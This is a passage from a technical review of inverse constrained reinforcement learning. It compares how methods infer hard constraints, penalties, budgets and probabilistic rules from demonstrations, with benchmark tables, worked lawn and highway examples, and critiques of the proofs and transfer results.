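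They tested it on a grid where, with some probability, the environment ignores the agent's action and moves it to a random neighbouring cell. As this probability rose, their method lost a little reward and broke slightly more rules. Two methods based on plain maximum entropy, including the one by Anwar and colleagues, failed. The test is good evidence for causal entropy because it varied the randomness directly.

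Baert and colleagues also reported better results than earlier methods on several simulated robots, but causal entropy cannot explain this improvement, because the robots' movements had no randomness. Part of it may come from pre-training the feature network, which they found raised the reward considerably.

### A common benchmark

Until 2022, each group tested its method on problems of its own design, which made the results hard to compare. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a shared set of tests with five simulated robots that have limits on where they may go, two highway driving tasks, and four small grids that make the inferred constraints visible.

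The highway tasks use recordings of traffic on German motorways, cut into 3,041 scenarios. The program controls one car while the others follow their recorded paths. In one task the car must not exceed 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and in the other it must stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

Liu and colleagues chose these limits themselves. Nobody knows which rules the recorded drivers followed, so no one could check whether a method had found them. Instead, Liu and colleagues trained agents that were given the chosen limits, and used these agents' successful runs as demonstrations. They would have preferred a gap nearer to two seconds, or about 60 metres at the average speed in the recordings, but even an agent that was given this rule kept driving off the road to maintain the gap. They settled on 20 metres, which is about two-thirds of a second at that speed.

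The benchmark measures the violation rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent breaks the true constraint at least once, and the feasible reward, which is the total reward the agent earns before its first violation. Both are necessary because a robot can avoid violations by standing still, and a reckless robot can earn a lot of reward.

Liu and colleagues compared four methods: the neural method of Anwar and colleagues, a plain classifier that separates expert paths from the learner's, the adversarial method, and a new method of their own. The new one learns a probability distribution over how permissible each action is, instead of a single value, so that it can represent uncertainty about the rule. The violation rates were as follows:

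| Task | Neural maximum-entropy | Distribution over constraints | Plain classifier | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 58% | 100% |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 84% | 42% |
| Highway, speed | 31% | 24% | 33% | 14% |
| Highway, distance | 41% | 31% | 33% | 19% |

No method was best on every task. The adversarial method had the lowest violation rate on both highway tasks, but its car often drove off the road, and its average reward was −19 on the speed task and −17 on the distance task. The other three methods averaged between −1 and 5 on these tasks. With the walker, the adversarial method broke no rules but earned a reward of 28, compared with 127 for the neural maximum-entropy method, which suggests that the walker hardly moved. The method that learns a distribution over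 constraints gave the best overall balance between reward and violations, but its violation rates were still high for a method meant to find limits that behaviour never crosses. It broke the rule in almost a third of episodes on the highway distance task and in more than half of episodes with the swimmer.

When Liu and colleagues imposed both highway limits at once, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell sharply. In a separate test, they added random noise to the robots' movements. Small amounts did little harm, and some methods broke fewer rules because the noise led them to infer stricter ones.

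On the grids, most methods learned to behave much like the expert, but the constraints they inferred were very different from the true ones and usually too large. The penalties against needless prohibitions had only a limited effect. Neither measure detects this problem, because an agent can score well on both with the wrong rule if the mistake concerns places it has no reason to visit.

Baert and colleagues used the benchmark in 2023 and reported a large improvement on the highway, where other drivers' behaviour is uncertain. Their violation rates cannot be compared with those in the table, because they count the share of time steps instead of episodes and end each test run at the first violation. An agent that first breaks the rule at step 100 of every run would have a rate of 1% on their measure and 100% on the original one. They also point out that the controlled car sometimes starts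 a highway scenario already breaking the limit, so even an agent that knows the rule cannot reach a rate of zero.

By 2024 the benchmark had grown from five robot tasks to ten, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues, with limits on speed, thigh angle and how fast a leg may turn, as well as on position. Xu and Liu, who co-wrote the survey, have also tested robots under several kinds of noise, including noise designed to be as disruptive as possible. The survey reports that their own method, which uses robust optimisation to plan for the worst case, performed best. Work on hard limits continues, and in 2026 Shah and colleagues still represent constraints as sets of forbidden states. However, each of the ten robot tasks and two highway tasks has a fixed limit on a single quantity, whereas the safe gap between merging cars varies with the circumstances.

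## Second view: rules are costs that people weigh against their goals

Most drivers keep to the speed limit, but many would break it to get an injured passenger to hospital. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) opens with emergencies of this kind. A learner that can represent only hard constraints must discard the recording of such a trip or infer that there is no speed limit. The paper's method would keep the recording and infer how much weight drivers give the speed limit, so the learner would obey the limit on ordinary trips and break it when enough is at stake.

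On this view, a rule is a soft constraint, meaning that breaking it carries a penalty. Glazier and colleagues want to know the size of the penalty so that an AI agent could make the trade-offs that people make, and a decision aid could alert people to trade-offs they might want to reconsider. Treating the rule as a prohibition would serve neither purpose, because it implies that nobody ever breaks the rule.

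### Fitting a penalty to behaviour

Their method is MESC-IRL, short for Max Entropy Inverse Soft-Constraint Inverse Reinforcement Learning. It keeps the nominal reward and subtracts a learned penalty from it:

R_C = R_N − R_R

R_N is the nominal reward for a step, R_R is the penalty, and R_C is the reward that the demonstrators appear to act on. Each is a weighted sum of features. In Glazier and colleagues' test grids, a step has 92 possible features: 81 for the cell, 8 for the direction of the move and 3 for the colour of the cell. A penalty can therefore apply to a particular cell, direction or colour.

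The learner looks for the penalties that make the demonstrations most likely under the causal-entropy model. It starts from a guess and changes the weight on each feature in proportion to

(how often the feature occurs in the model's paths) − (how often it occurs in the demonstrations)

If the model steps on blue cells more often than the demonstrators do, the penalty on blue rises. Fitting stops when the two frequencies match. Since the nominal reward stays fixed, the penalties are in the same units as that reward.

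An earlier method by Wu and Lin also added a term to the reward, based on how often demonstrators took each action. Glazier and colleagues object that counting alone would produce false rules against many actions that just happen to be rare, and that the method would require a designer to set several thresholds by hand.

### The lawn, with one walker who crosses

Suppose one of ten walkers passing the lawn crosses it. Under Scobee and Sastry's method, this one crossing rules out a prohibition on walking on the grass.

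MESC-IRL can still find a rule. With no penalty, the model predicts that 88% of walkers will cross, but only 10% did, so the penalty w rises. When w reaches 2, it cancels the two steps saved by crossing, and the model predicts 50%. The frequencies match when

exp(−4 − w) / (exp(−4 − w) + exp(−6)) = 0.1

which gives w = 2 + ln 9, or about 4.2. With this penalty, the data are about 9 million times more likely than with no rule. If nobody had crossed, the frequencies would never quite match and w would grow without limit. A hard constraint is therefore the extreme case of a penalty.

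Now suppose the walkers are in a hurry, and each step costs three times as much. Crossing costs 12 plus the penalty of 4.2, for a total of 16.2, and going round costs 18. The model predicts that 86% will cross. The rule and its penalty are unchanged, but the shortcut now saves 6 in step costs instead of 2.

The 86% prediction depends on the assumption that β = 1, where β measures how carefully people optimise. With β = 0.5, a penalty of 6.4 fits the same ten walkers, and the model predicts that 45% of walkers in a hurry will cross. With β = 2, the penalty is 3.1 and the prediction is 99.7%. All three versions fit the calm walkers perfectly, so predicting behaviour in an emergency would require knowing β from another source.

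Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, argues for learning constraints instead of penalties, partly because a penalty that keeps an agent out of unsafe states in one environment may be too small in another. Gaurav is concerned with rules that should hold whatever the agent would gain by breaking them. An ambulance may break the speed limit, but a delivery van shouldn't drive along the pavement however late it is. If a learner assigns a finite penalty to breaking each rule, a large enough reward would justify breaking any of them.

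### Turning penalties into probabilities

A penalty of 5 is large if a typical step costs 1 and small if it costs 100. Glazier and colleagues therefore convert each penalty into a probability that the step is forbidden:

ζ = sigmoid( (R_R − σ) / σ )

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The scale σ combines the spread of rewards across steps in the nominal model with their spread in the learned one. A penalty equal to σ gives ζ = 0.5, and a penalty of 3σ gives 0.88. ζ therefore puts penalties from different environments on a common scale. Choosing a threshold for ζ and treating every step above it as forbidden also allows a comparison with methods that learn prohibitions.

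However, ζ is a rescaled penalty, not a probability in the usual sense. A penalty of zero still gives ζ = 0.27. A few rules with very large penalties increase σ, which lowers ζ for all the rules with smaller ones. Most importantly, the formula does not include the number of demonstrations, so a penalty fitted to ten walkers gets the same ζ as an equal penalty fitted to ten thousand. ζ is therefore poorly suited to judging how much confidence to place in a constraint, although Glazier and colleagues suggest using it that way. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses confidence directly.

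### Tests on small grids

Glazier and colleagues tested MESC-IRL on 9 by 9 grids like the one Scobee and Sastry used. The agent loses 4 points for a move along a row or column, about 5.7 for a diagonal move, and 50 for breaking a rule. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal. In the tests with randomness, each action has a 10% chance of failing, and the agent then makes a random move.

They compared the two methods on a single grid with hard constraints and no randomness, averaging the results over ten independent sets of 100 demonstrations. They counted false positives, meaning constraints that the learner reported but that did not exist, and measured how closely the learned model reproduced the demonstrations. A threshold of ζ ≥ 0.6 gave the best results. Thresholds above 0.7 produced fewer false positives but missed so many constraints that the model no longer matched the demonstrations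 well. At 0.6, MESC-IRL did better than the older algorithm when there were few demonstrations and about as well when there were many. Learning penalties therefore did not reduce accuracy on a problem where the rules were prohibitions, although the threshold was the one that worked best on this grid.

The tests of soft constraints used random grids with the start and goal at least 8 moves apart, six blue cells, six green cells and six penalised ones. A false positive was a feature with no true penalty whose ζ was too high by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.2, the method produced almost no false positives, even from few demonstrations, and errors fell as the number of demonstrations grew. The results were similar with and without randomness.

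These tests show that MESC-IRL can find where the penalties are, but not that it can learn how large they are. A penalty of 50 outweighs twelve ordinary moves. On a 9 by 9 grid with a handful of penalised cells, there is nearly always a detour that loses less than that, so the simulated demonstrators had little reason to break a rule on purpose and would have behaved much the same with a penalty of 100. The lawn example has the same problem. About one walker in 3,000 crosses with a penalty of 10 and practically nobody does with a penalty of 50, so a hundred demonstrations would not be enough to distinguish the two. If nobody breaks a rule, their behaviour sets only a lower limit on its penalty. The size would matter in an emergency that made the shortcut worth 30, when nearly everyone would cross with a penalty of 10 but not with a penalty of 50.

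In 2022 Glazier and colleagues reported false positives but not false negatives, which are real constraints that the learner misses. They were partly following Scobee and Sastry, who had done the same, but they also argued that false negatives can be very misleading. If some forbidden cells lie in a far corner where no sensible path goes, the demonstrations contain no information about them, and a method that looks for the smallest adequate set of rules should leave them out. This argument is fair for remote cells but does not apply to cells on the direct route. Counting only the places that an agent without the rule would probably visit could have separated the two cases. The 2021 version did report false negatives, which became less common as the number of demonstrations grew, and the method rarely underestimated the probability of a real constraint.

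All the demonstrators in these tests were simulated. Glazier and colleagues planned experiments with people, and in 2021 they combined the learned penalties with a psychological model of how people choose between a rule and a goal. In 2022 they also tested whether penalties learned on one grid help on another. None of the tests included the emergency that motivated the work.

### A budget instead of a price

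Gaurav and colleagues use "soft constraint" differently, to mean a limit on average cost. A budget of one crossing per ten trips fits the ten calm walkers as well as the penalty of 4.2 does. But 86% of the hurried walkers would cross under the penalty, which works like a tax, compared with only 10% under the budget, which works like a quota.

A budget can allow for emergencies if the task it covers includes them. Suppose one trip in ten is urgent and the budget applies to all trips together. The best policy then reserves crossings for the urgent trips, where each one gains 6 instead of 2. Learning such a budget requires recordings that show which trips were urgent. If the recordings include only unhurried walkers, the learner will infer a budget that makes no allowance for urgent trips.

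Gaurav and colleagues set the budget d in advance and learn the cost function c. They lose nothing by this, since doubling both the budget and every cost leaves the rule unchanged. In theory, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward while its average cost stays within d, and add it to a list.
2. Choose a new cost function that makes the cheapest policy on the list as expensive as possible, while keeping the expert's average cost within d.
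3. Repeat until the learner's policy matches the expert's.

On the lawn, with d = 0.1, the learner begins by crossing on every trip. The expert crosses on one trip in ten, so the algorithm can raise the cost of a crossing to 1 without pushing the expert's average cost above 0.1. The learner's average cost is then 1, far over budget. The best policy within budget is to cross on one trip in ten, as the expert does.

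Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with a policy that behaves exactly like the expert if there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns the same expected reward as the expert's. The proof is by contradiction. If the learner's final policy differed from the expert's, every policy on the list would earn more reward than the expert. A cost function proportional to the reward would then put all of them over budget, so the procedure would not have stopped.

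The cost function in that proof amounts to the rule "do not earn more than the expert". This rule would explain almost any demonstration, but it is useless as an account of the rules people follow. The theorem therefore guarantees that the learner will imitate the expert, but not that it will find the expert's constraint. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not recover the true constraint.

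The practical version lacks the guarantee. It raises the average cost of a mixture of the policies on the list, rather than the cost of the lowest-cost policy, which is hard to compute. It gives more weight to policies and paths unlike the expert's, to avoid raising and lowering the cost of the same states at once. In this step, it also uses a fixed weight instead of the Lagrange multiplier, which made training oscillate.

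### Tests of the average-budget method

Gaurav and colleagues compared their method with two that the 2022 benchmark also included: the neural method of Anwar and colleagues, which learns hard constraints, and the adversarial method. The tasks were two 7 by 7 grids, two versions of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and the simulated ant and half-cheetah. The table gives the mean squared difference between the learned cost and the true one, where 0 is a perfect match:

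| Task | Average budget | Neural, hard constraints | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Grid B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Cart and pole, stay right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Cart and pole, stay central | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Ant | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The average-budget method recovered the most accurate constraint on every task. Gaurav and colleagues note that the neural method may need more careful tuning for each task, so the method itself may not explain the whole gap. A more accurate constraint did not always lead to better imitation. On the half-cheetah, the neural method imitated the expert more closely even though its constraint was much less accurate.

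The error on grid A fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when moves had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, apparently because the learner visited more states and found out more about which ones to avoid. At 50%, the demonstrations were so noisy that the error rose back to 0.08.

A test on real behaviour used about 100 recordings from one of the German motorway scenarios in the HighD dataset. The simulated car has to drive from one end of a stretch of road to the other without hitting anyone, and the learned constraint depends on its speed and its distance from the car in front. The inferred minimum distance, measured between the centres of the cars, was roughly 60 to 80 metres at 72 km/h and 125 to 150 metres near 144 km/h. Both ranges equal about 3 to 4 seconds of travel, although nothing in the learner's setup specified that the gap should grow with speed.

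The other two methods produced the same pattern, with somewhat longer gaps at high speed. They also forbade some very large gaps, which makes no sense as a safety rule, and more of the situations that the recorded drivers had been in. The average-budget method has a real advantage here, but, as with the 2022 benchmark, no one can check its result against the drivers' actual rule. The inferred gap is about twice the Highway Code's minimum of two seconds. The drivers may have been cautious, or the traffic may have been so light that they seldom came close to another car, in which case the inferred gap reflects traffic conditions rather than a rule.

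Gaurav and colleagues expect a similar problem with imperfect demonstrators. Their method assumes that the expert does as well as the constraint allows. If the expert is clumsy, they suspect that the method would learn a constraint under which the clumsy behavior is the best option.

### Rules that hold with a set probability

An average budget of 3 units of energy per trip does not stop an agent from exceeding 3 units on every second trip. In the 2025 thesis, Gaurav extended the method to constraints that limit how often this happens:

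P(total cost of a trip ≤ d) ≥ δ

With d = 3 and δ = 0.9, at least nine trips in ten must use no more than 3 units. The size of a violation doesn't matter, so an agent that used 3 units on nine trips and 100 on the tenth would comply. Setting δ to 1 gives a hard constraint.

A simple way to learn such a rule is to reuse the average-budget method with a smaller budget. Gaurav proves that if the average cost is at most d(1 − δ), a trip's cost stays within d with probability at least δ. For example, an average budget of 0.3 units keeps at least nine trips in ten within 3 units. Costs are never negative, so if more than a tenth of trips cost over 3 units, those trips alone would bring the average above 0.3.

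The reduced budget is also far stricter than necessary. An agent that used 2 units on every trip would satisfy the original rule but use almost seven times the reduced budget. Gaurav therefore also developed a method that learns the probabilistic constraint directly. It alternates between policy and cost function as before, but uses the share of trips over the limit instead of the average cost. Because a trip is either over the limit or not, this measure has a sharp step with no slope for training a neural network, so Gaurav replaces the step with a smooth curve.

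In four simulated tasks, policies trained with the reduced budget stayed within the limit more often than required: 86% of trips against a target of 60% on a grid, 95% against 70% with the cart and pole, 85% against 70% with the ant, and 72% against 50% with the half-cheetah. The direct method came closer to the targets, at 72%, 71%, 72% and 61% respectively. It also recovered a more accurate constraint in every task except the ant, where its error was 0.13 against 0.02 with the reduced budget. On the grid, the difference in error was negligible (0.07 against 0.08).

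The thesis's proof that the direct method converges to the expert's behaviour has a gap. The proof relies on a cost function with the same value everywhere, which would put the expert over the limit on every trip, and the algorithm does not allow that. The case for the direct method therefore depends on the experiments.

Gaurav also applied the method to the motorway recordings, with δ set to 0.5 and then to 0.9. At 0.9 the learned constraint forbade nothing that the drivers had done, much as a hard constraint would. At 0.5 it was stricter, forbidding some of the situations they had been in. By setting δ, the designer can therefore learn from the same recordings either a loose rule that nearly everyone keeps or a strict one that people often break. If one walker in ten crosses the lawn, "keep off the grass" is an acceptable rule at δ = 0.9 but not at δ = 0.95.

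## Third view: a learned constraint is only a penalty in the reward

Many constraint-learning methods learn a cost function together with a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the cost that makes the policy keep to the limit. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the multiplier is unnecessary because the learned cost function can already include that weight. The cost is then a penalty subtracted from the known reward, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can find it.

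Glazier and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the reward, but they do so to describe how people treat rules. Hugessen and colleagues make a claim about algorithms. One of their examples is controlling power networks, where human operators and automatic controllers already respect safety rules that nobody has fully written down. A new controller should run the network more efficiently without breaking those rules.

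### Three nested searches

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) treats constraint inference as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a constrained problem inside it. This gives three nested searches, for a cost function c, a multiplier λ and a policy π, which share one score:

score = J(expert, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

J(π, f) is the average total of f along the paths that policy π produces. The same score can be written as

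score = [J(expert, r) − J(π, r)] + λ [J(π, c) − J(expert, c)]

The first bracket is the expert's reward minus the learner's, and the second is the learner's cost minus the expert's. Training changes the policy to lower the score, and changes the cost function and multiplier to raise it. The multiplier grows while the learner's cost is above the expert's, so the expert's average cost serves as the budget.

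The learner has to find the right multiplier for each cost function and train a policy for each multiplier. In practice, programs update the cost function, multiplier and policy in turn, and an error in one disturbs the other two.

### The theorem that removes one search

In the score, λ and c appear only as a product. On the lawn, a cost of 1 per crossing with a multiplier of 3 gives a penalty of 3, and so does a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1. Hugessen and colleagues therefore drop the multiplier and search only for a cost and a policy:

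score = J(expert, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

The two-part search reaches the same best score as the original three-part search, provided that any positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed. The proof has two steps. Setting λ to 1 turns the three-part search into the two-part one, so the three-part search can do at least as well. Conversely, any product λc that the three-part search can reach is an allowed cost function, so the two-part search can reach it too.

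The learner still needs the multiplier when a designer fixes the cost function in advance. If the designer assigns each crossing a cost of 1, the learner has to find out how heavily to weigh that cost against the reward.

The condition on multiples excludes the classifier that Anwar and colleagues used, because its output lies between 0 and 1. Without a multiplier, the learner cannot express a penalty of 3 on a single step. Hugessen and colleagues use a network whose output can exceed 1. They also keep the cost positive, or nearly so, because a constraint should never reward behaviour.

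A second part of the theorem covers rewards and costs that are weighted sums of the same features, with any weights allowed. In that case, any solution found by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also solves the constraint problem.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns the score, which measures how well the learner matches the expert. It does not show that either search finds the rule the expert followed. Gaurav and colleagues' convergence proof has the same limitation.

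### Tests on five simulated bodies

Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on the five simulated robots from the 2022 benchmark. They trained each version for 5 million steps with five random seeds. They compared each one with the benchmark's versions of the neural maximum-entropy method, which uses a multiplier, and the adversarial method, which does not.

Their basic version clips the cost to between 0 and 20, which technically breaks the theorem's condition. An improved version makes three changes:

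- It replaces the clipping with a penalty on any cost assigned to the expert's own steps. Elsewhere, the cost can grow as large as necessary.
- It uses separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because the reward stays fixed during training while the cost keeps changing.
- It periodically resets the last layer of some networks, so that habits learned before the cost took shape do not persist.

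The basic version broke the rule significantly less often than the neural maximum-entropy method on three of four summary statistics. Its rewards were generally higher, but not always significantly. The improved version earned significantly more reward before its first violation on all four statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. Most of the gain over the basic version came from replacing the clipping. The other two changes helped slightly when combined, but neither helped alone.

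These are averages over all five robots. On three of them, at least one version of the new method clearly earned more reward at a similar violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped. Results also varied a lot between seeds, which Hugessen and colleagues name as a priority for future work.

A more serious limitation is that the methods used different algorithms to train the policy. The new method used soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, while the benchmark's methods used proximal policy optimisation, which learns mainly from fresh experience. Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild the neural maximum-entropy method with soft actor-critic, but none of the six settings they tried worked consistently. They therefore do not conclude that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is better in every case. The tests show that a learner can match the older method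 without a multiplier, but they don't establish that removing the multiplier caused the improvement.

The new method was also easier to set up. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only the cost network's learning rate for each robot, choosing between two values, whereas earlier methods needed many task-specific settings.

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up, applied the method to small robot cars that should stay in the right-hand lane. The known reward was for speed, and the learner inferred a cost from a simulated expert that followed the centre of the lane. On a large loop, after 4 million steps, the car spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as a car trained on speed alone. It still left the lane more often than a car trained on a hand-designed reward, but that car barely moved forward. The best of three trained policies managed a few turns on a real track without adjustment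 for the move from simulation.

All of this training involved exploring the environment while the learned cost function was still wrong. This is harmless in a simulator, but Zhang and colleagues object that it can be expensive or dangerous in real systems. Hugessen and colleagues suggest a remedy that follows from their theorem, which is to adapt existing versions of inverse reinforcement learning that work entirely from recorded data. They left this for future work.

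### How much data each approach needs

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches mathematically. They call the penalty a reward correction, since the learner adds it to a reward that is already known. In their analysis, the learner can query any state and action in a simulator, and each query returns a next state and the action the expert would take. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries needed is at most

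reward correction: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

explicit constraint: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward, and ε is the learner's allowed error. σ depends on the largest cost and reward and grows when another action has almost the same value as the expert's choice.

The bound for explicit constraints is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², ignoring σ and the other constants. This is about 11 when the discount factor γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. The learner uses the extra queries to estimate whether each action would have earned more than the expert's, which is how it identifies forbidden actions. A reward correction only has to make the expert's behaviour the best available.

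However, both formulas are upper bounds on the number of queries needed, so they do not prove that learning an explicit constraint must take more data. Also, ε measures error in rewards in one formula and error in costs in the other. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the reward correction did converge sooner in the environment where it was learned.

### The same penalty in a new setting

The main objection is that a reward penalty may not transfer well when the environment changes. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argued that a learner can include safety in the reward, but must represent it explicitly to efficiently transfer what it has learned. Yue and colleagues later worked out when a reward correction fails.

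Suppose the learner has inferred a penalty of 5 for crossing the lawn, and a walker always takes the route with the lowest total penalty. Crossing takes 4 steps and going round takes 6. If each step adds a penalty of 1, crossing totals 4 + 5 = 9 and going round totals 6, so the walker goes round. If each step adds 3, crossing totals 12 + 5 = 17 and going round totals 18, so the walker crosses. A prohibition would keep the walker off the lawn in both cases.

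In general, an agent breaks the rule when a change in the setting shifts the comparison in favour of breaking it by more than the margin by which obeying was originally better. In the original setting, going round is better by 3. Raising the cost of a step adds 8 to the cost of crossing and 12 to the cost of going round, a shift of 4 in favour of crossing, so the walker breaks the rule. Yue and colleagues show that changes in the reward, the dynamics and the best policy can all contribute to such a shift.

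Any penalty above 2 makes an optimising walker go round the lawn, and training does little to raise the penalty further once the walker's behaviour matches the expert's. The learned penalty therefore tends to be only slightly above 2. If it were 2.1, the walker would cross the lawn as soon as each step reduced the reward by more than 1.05.

One of their examples is a grid of ten cells with a reward of 10 at the goal and a forbidden cell on the shortest route. With a penalty of 3 for entering that cell, the detour is worth 2.4 and the shortcut 1.9, so the agent takes the detour. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves are random. The shortcut is worth 6.8 there and the detour about 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward would have been enough to cause this, since even without the randomness the detour would be worth only 4.8, still less than the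 shortcut.

For explicit hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that the learned cost prevents a forbidden action in the new environment if the action would earn more than the expert's choice in both the original and new environments, and the error in the learned cost is small enough. Under these conditions, the learned cost of the action is positive, and a budget of zero rules out any positive cost. The guarantee therefore does not cover a new danger, such as a pond that no demonstrator had a reason to avoid.

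It also doesn't show whether the agent will do its task well, since a rule that forbids everything would be safe. Another theorem limits the loss of performance when the true constraint stays the same, the dynamics change little, the learned cost is accurate and the agent keeps exploring. The constants in this limit grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans, so the theorem identifies what matters for transfer but doesn't give a useful number for most tasks.

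### Experiments on transfer

Yue and colleagues tested transfer on four 7-by-7 grids. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 in the original environments and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. The reward corrections led to unsafe policies in the new environments. With explicit costs, violations fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's.

They also tested a soft constraint, meaning a budget on average cost, on one grid where they changed only the reward. The reward correction stayed safe when the goal was worth up to 1.4 times its original value, but failed at 1.6 times and above. The explicit cost stayed safe at every value tested, up to twice the original.

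Another test, with the simulated half-cheetah, raised the reward by 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. The reward correction again failed to prevent violations, while the explicit cost did better. This is weaker evidence, because the test used only three seeds and changed two things at once. It also used the basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method, without the three improvements.

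An explicit cost can also fail when the dynamics change. Suppose the budget is 0.8 and entering a forbidden cell has a true cost of 1. A learned cost of 0.85 is enough to rule out a shortcut through the cell, so the algorithm may settle on that value. In a new environment, the move into the cell succeeds only nine times in ten. The true average cost is now 0.9, which is still over the budget, but the learned average cost is 0.765, so the agent takes the shortcut. Yue and colleagues give this example, and claim only that explicit soft constraints are robust to changes in the reward, not in the dynamics.

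Qadri and colleagues show a related problem with hard constraints. An inferred constraint tends to include both failures and the states from which the expert's vehicle could no longer avoid them. They compare this to learning a value function instead of a reward. Because those states depend on how the vehicle moves, even an explicit constraint may carry over poorly to a vehicle that moves differently.

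### Carrying the penalty over as a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues anticipated the problem of changing rewards. Their method learns the cost as a penalty, but they point out that a user can carry it into a new task as a constraint and find a new multiplier there. On the lawn, the learned function assigns 5 to a crossing and 0 to going round. If each step costs 3, crossing costs 12 + 5λ, so any multiplier λ above 1.2 keeps the walker off the grass. Because the new multiplier rescales the penalty, the learned function only has to be right about where the penalty applies.

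This is a good answer to the lawn example, and the experiments by Yue and colleagues do not test it, because they add the learned correction to the new reward without reweighting it. However, each new task requires another search for a multiplier, so the method simplifies learning the constraint but not using it. The user must also set a budget. A budget of zero would be too strict for a neural network that assigns a small cost to almost everything, as Anwar and colleagues found with their classifier.

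The answer also assumes that the rule should hold however much the walker would gain by breaking it. If people weigh rules against their goals, the walker may be right to cross at 17 instead of 18. The penalty of 5 would then be what keeping off the grass is worth, and a hurried walker saves 6 by crossing. Yue and colleagues count every such crossing as a failure because they study rules that are meant to be hard. Treating a rule as hard is reasonable for a car approaching a pedestrian but not for an ambulance at a speed limit. Even for the ambulance, the learned penalty may be a poor guide, because demonstrators who never break a rule reveal only a lower limit on its penalty.

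### Budgets that no penalty can replace

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that some constraints have no equivalent penalty. Suppose a budget allows one crossing in ten trips. The best policy is to cross at random on a tenth of trips. If a penalty replaces the budget, a walker who always takes the best option will mix the two routes only if they are worth exactly the same, which requires a penalty of exactly 2. But at that penalty, crossing on every trip is just as good, even though it uses ten times the budget. In some tasks, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could infer has this flaw.

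The second result concerns experts who share a constraint but have different goals. If hurried walkers, who lose 3 units of reward per step, keep to the same budget, the two routes are equally good for them only if the penalty is 6. A single budget can therefore explain the behavior of both the calm and the hurried walkers, but no single penalty can.

This does not contradict the theorem by Hugessen and colleagues. They proved that the two searches reach the same best score, which does not guarantee that every optimal policy for the learned reward is safe. Their method also trains policies that keep some randomness. With such policies, the penalty of 4.2 from the earlier lawn example keeps calm walkers within the budget, but not hurried ones. Tests on the five simulated robots could not reveal this problem because the constraints were mainly fixed limits on position and each robot had only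 one goal.

### One value for reward and safety

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, go further and do not try to recover a constraint at all. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, learns a single Q-value for each state and action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. The reward at each step is

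R = φ × (task reward) + (1 − φ) × log φ

where φ is a network's estimate of the probability that the state resembles those in the demonstrations. In a familiar state, φ is near 1 and the agent receives the task reward. In an unfamiliar one, it receives mostly a penalty, such as about −4.6 when φ is 0.01. An action that leads back to familiar states therefore has a higher value than one that leads further away. SafeQIL also discourages the value of an unfamiliar state from rising above that of a comparable demonstrated state, so that a large task reward cannot easily outweigh the lack of evidence that the state is safe.

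They tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks with 40 human demonstrations each and three seeds. The table gives the average reward and safety cost per episode, in that order:

| Task | SafeQIL | Distribution over constraints | Imitation only | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
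| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL's cost was between 30% and 92% lower than the unconstrained agent's on the four tasks. It was also lower than the neural maximum-entropy method's on every task, under both settings that Papadopoulos and Vouros tried. The method that learns a distribution over constraints did better than SafeQIL at circling, earning about the same reward at a much lower cost. SafeQIL's rewards were negative on the last two tasks, so it avoided some violations but mostly failed at the tasks themselves. The human demonstrators had zero cost on every task. Except at circling, no algorithm came close to matching both their cost and their reward.

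When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, most of the methods became less reliable. They suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, leaving the algorithms with conflicting actions for similar states.

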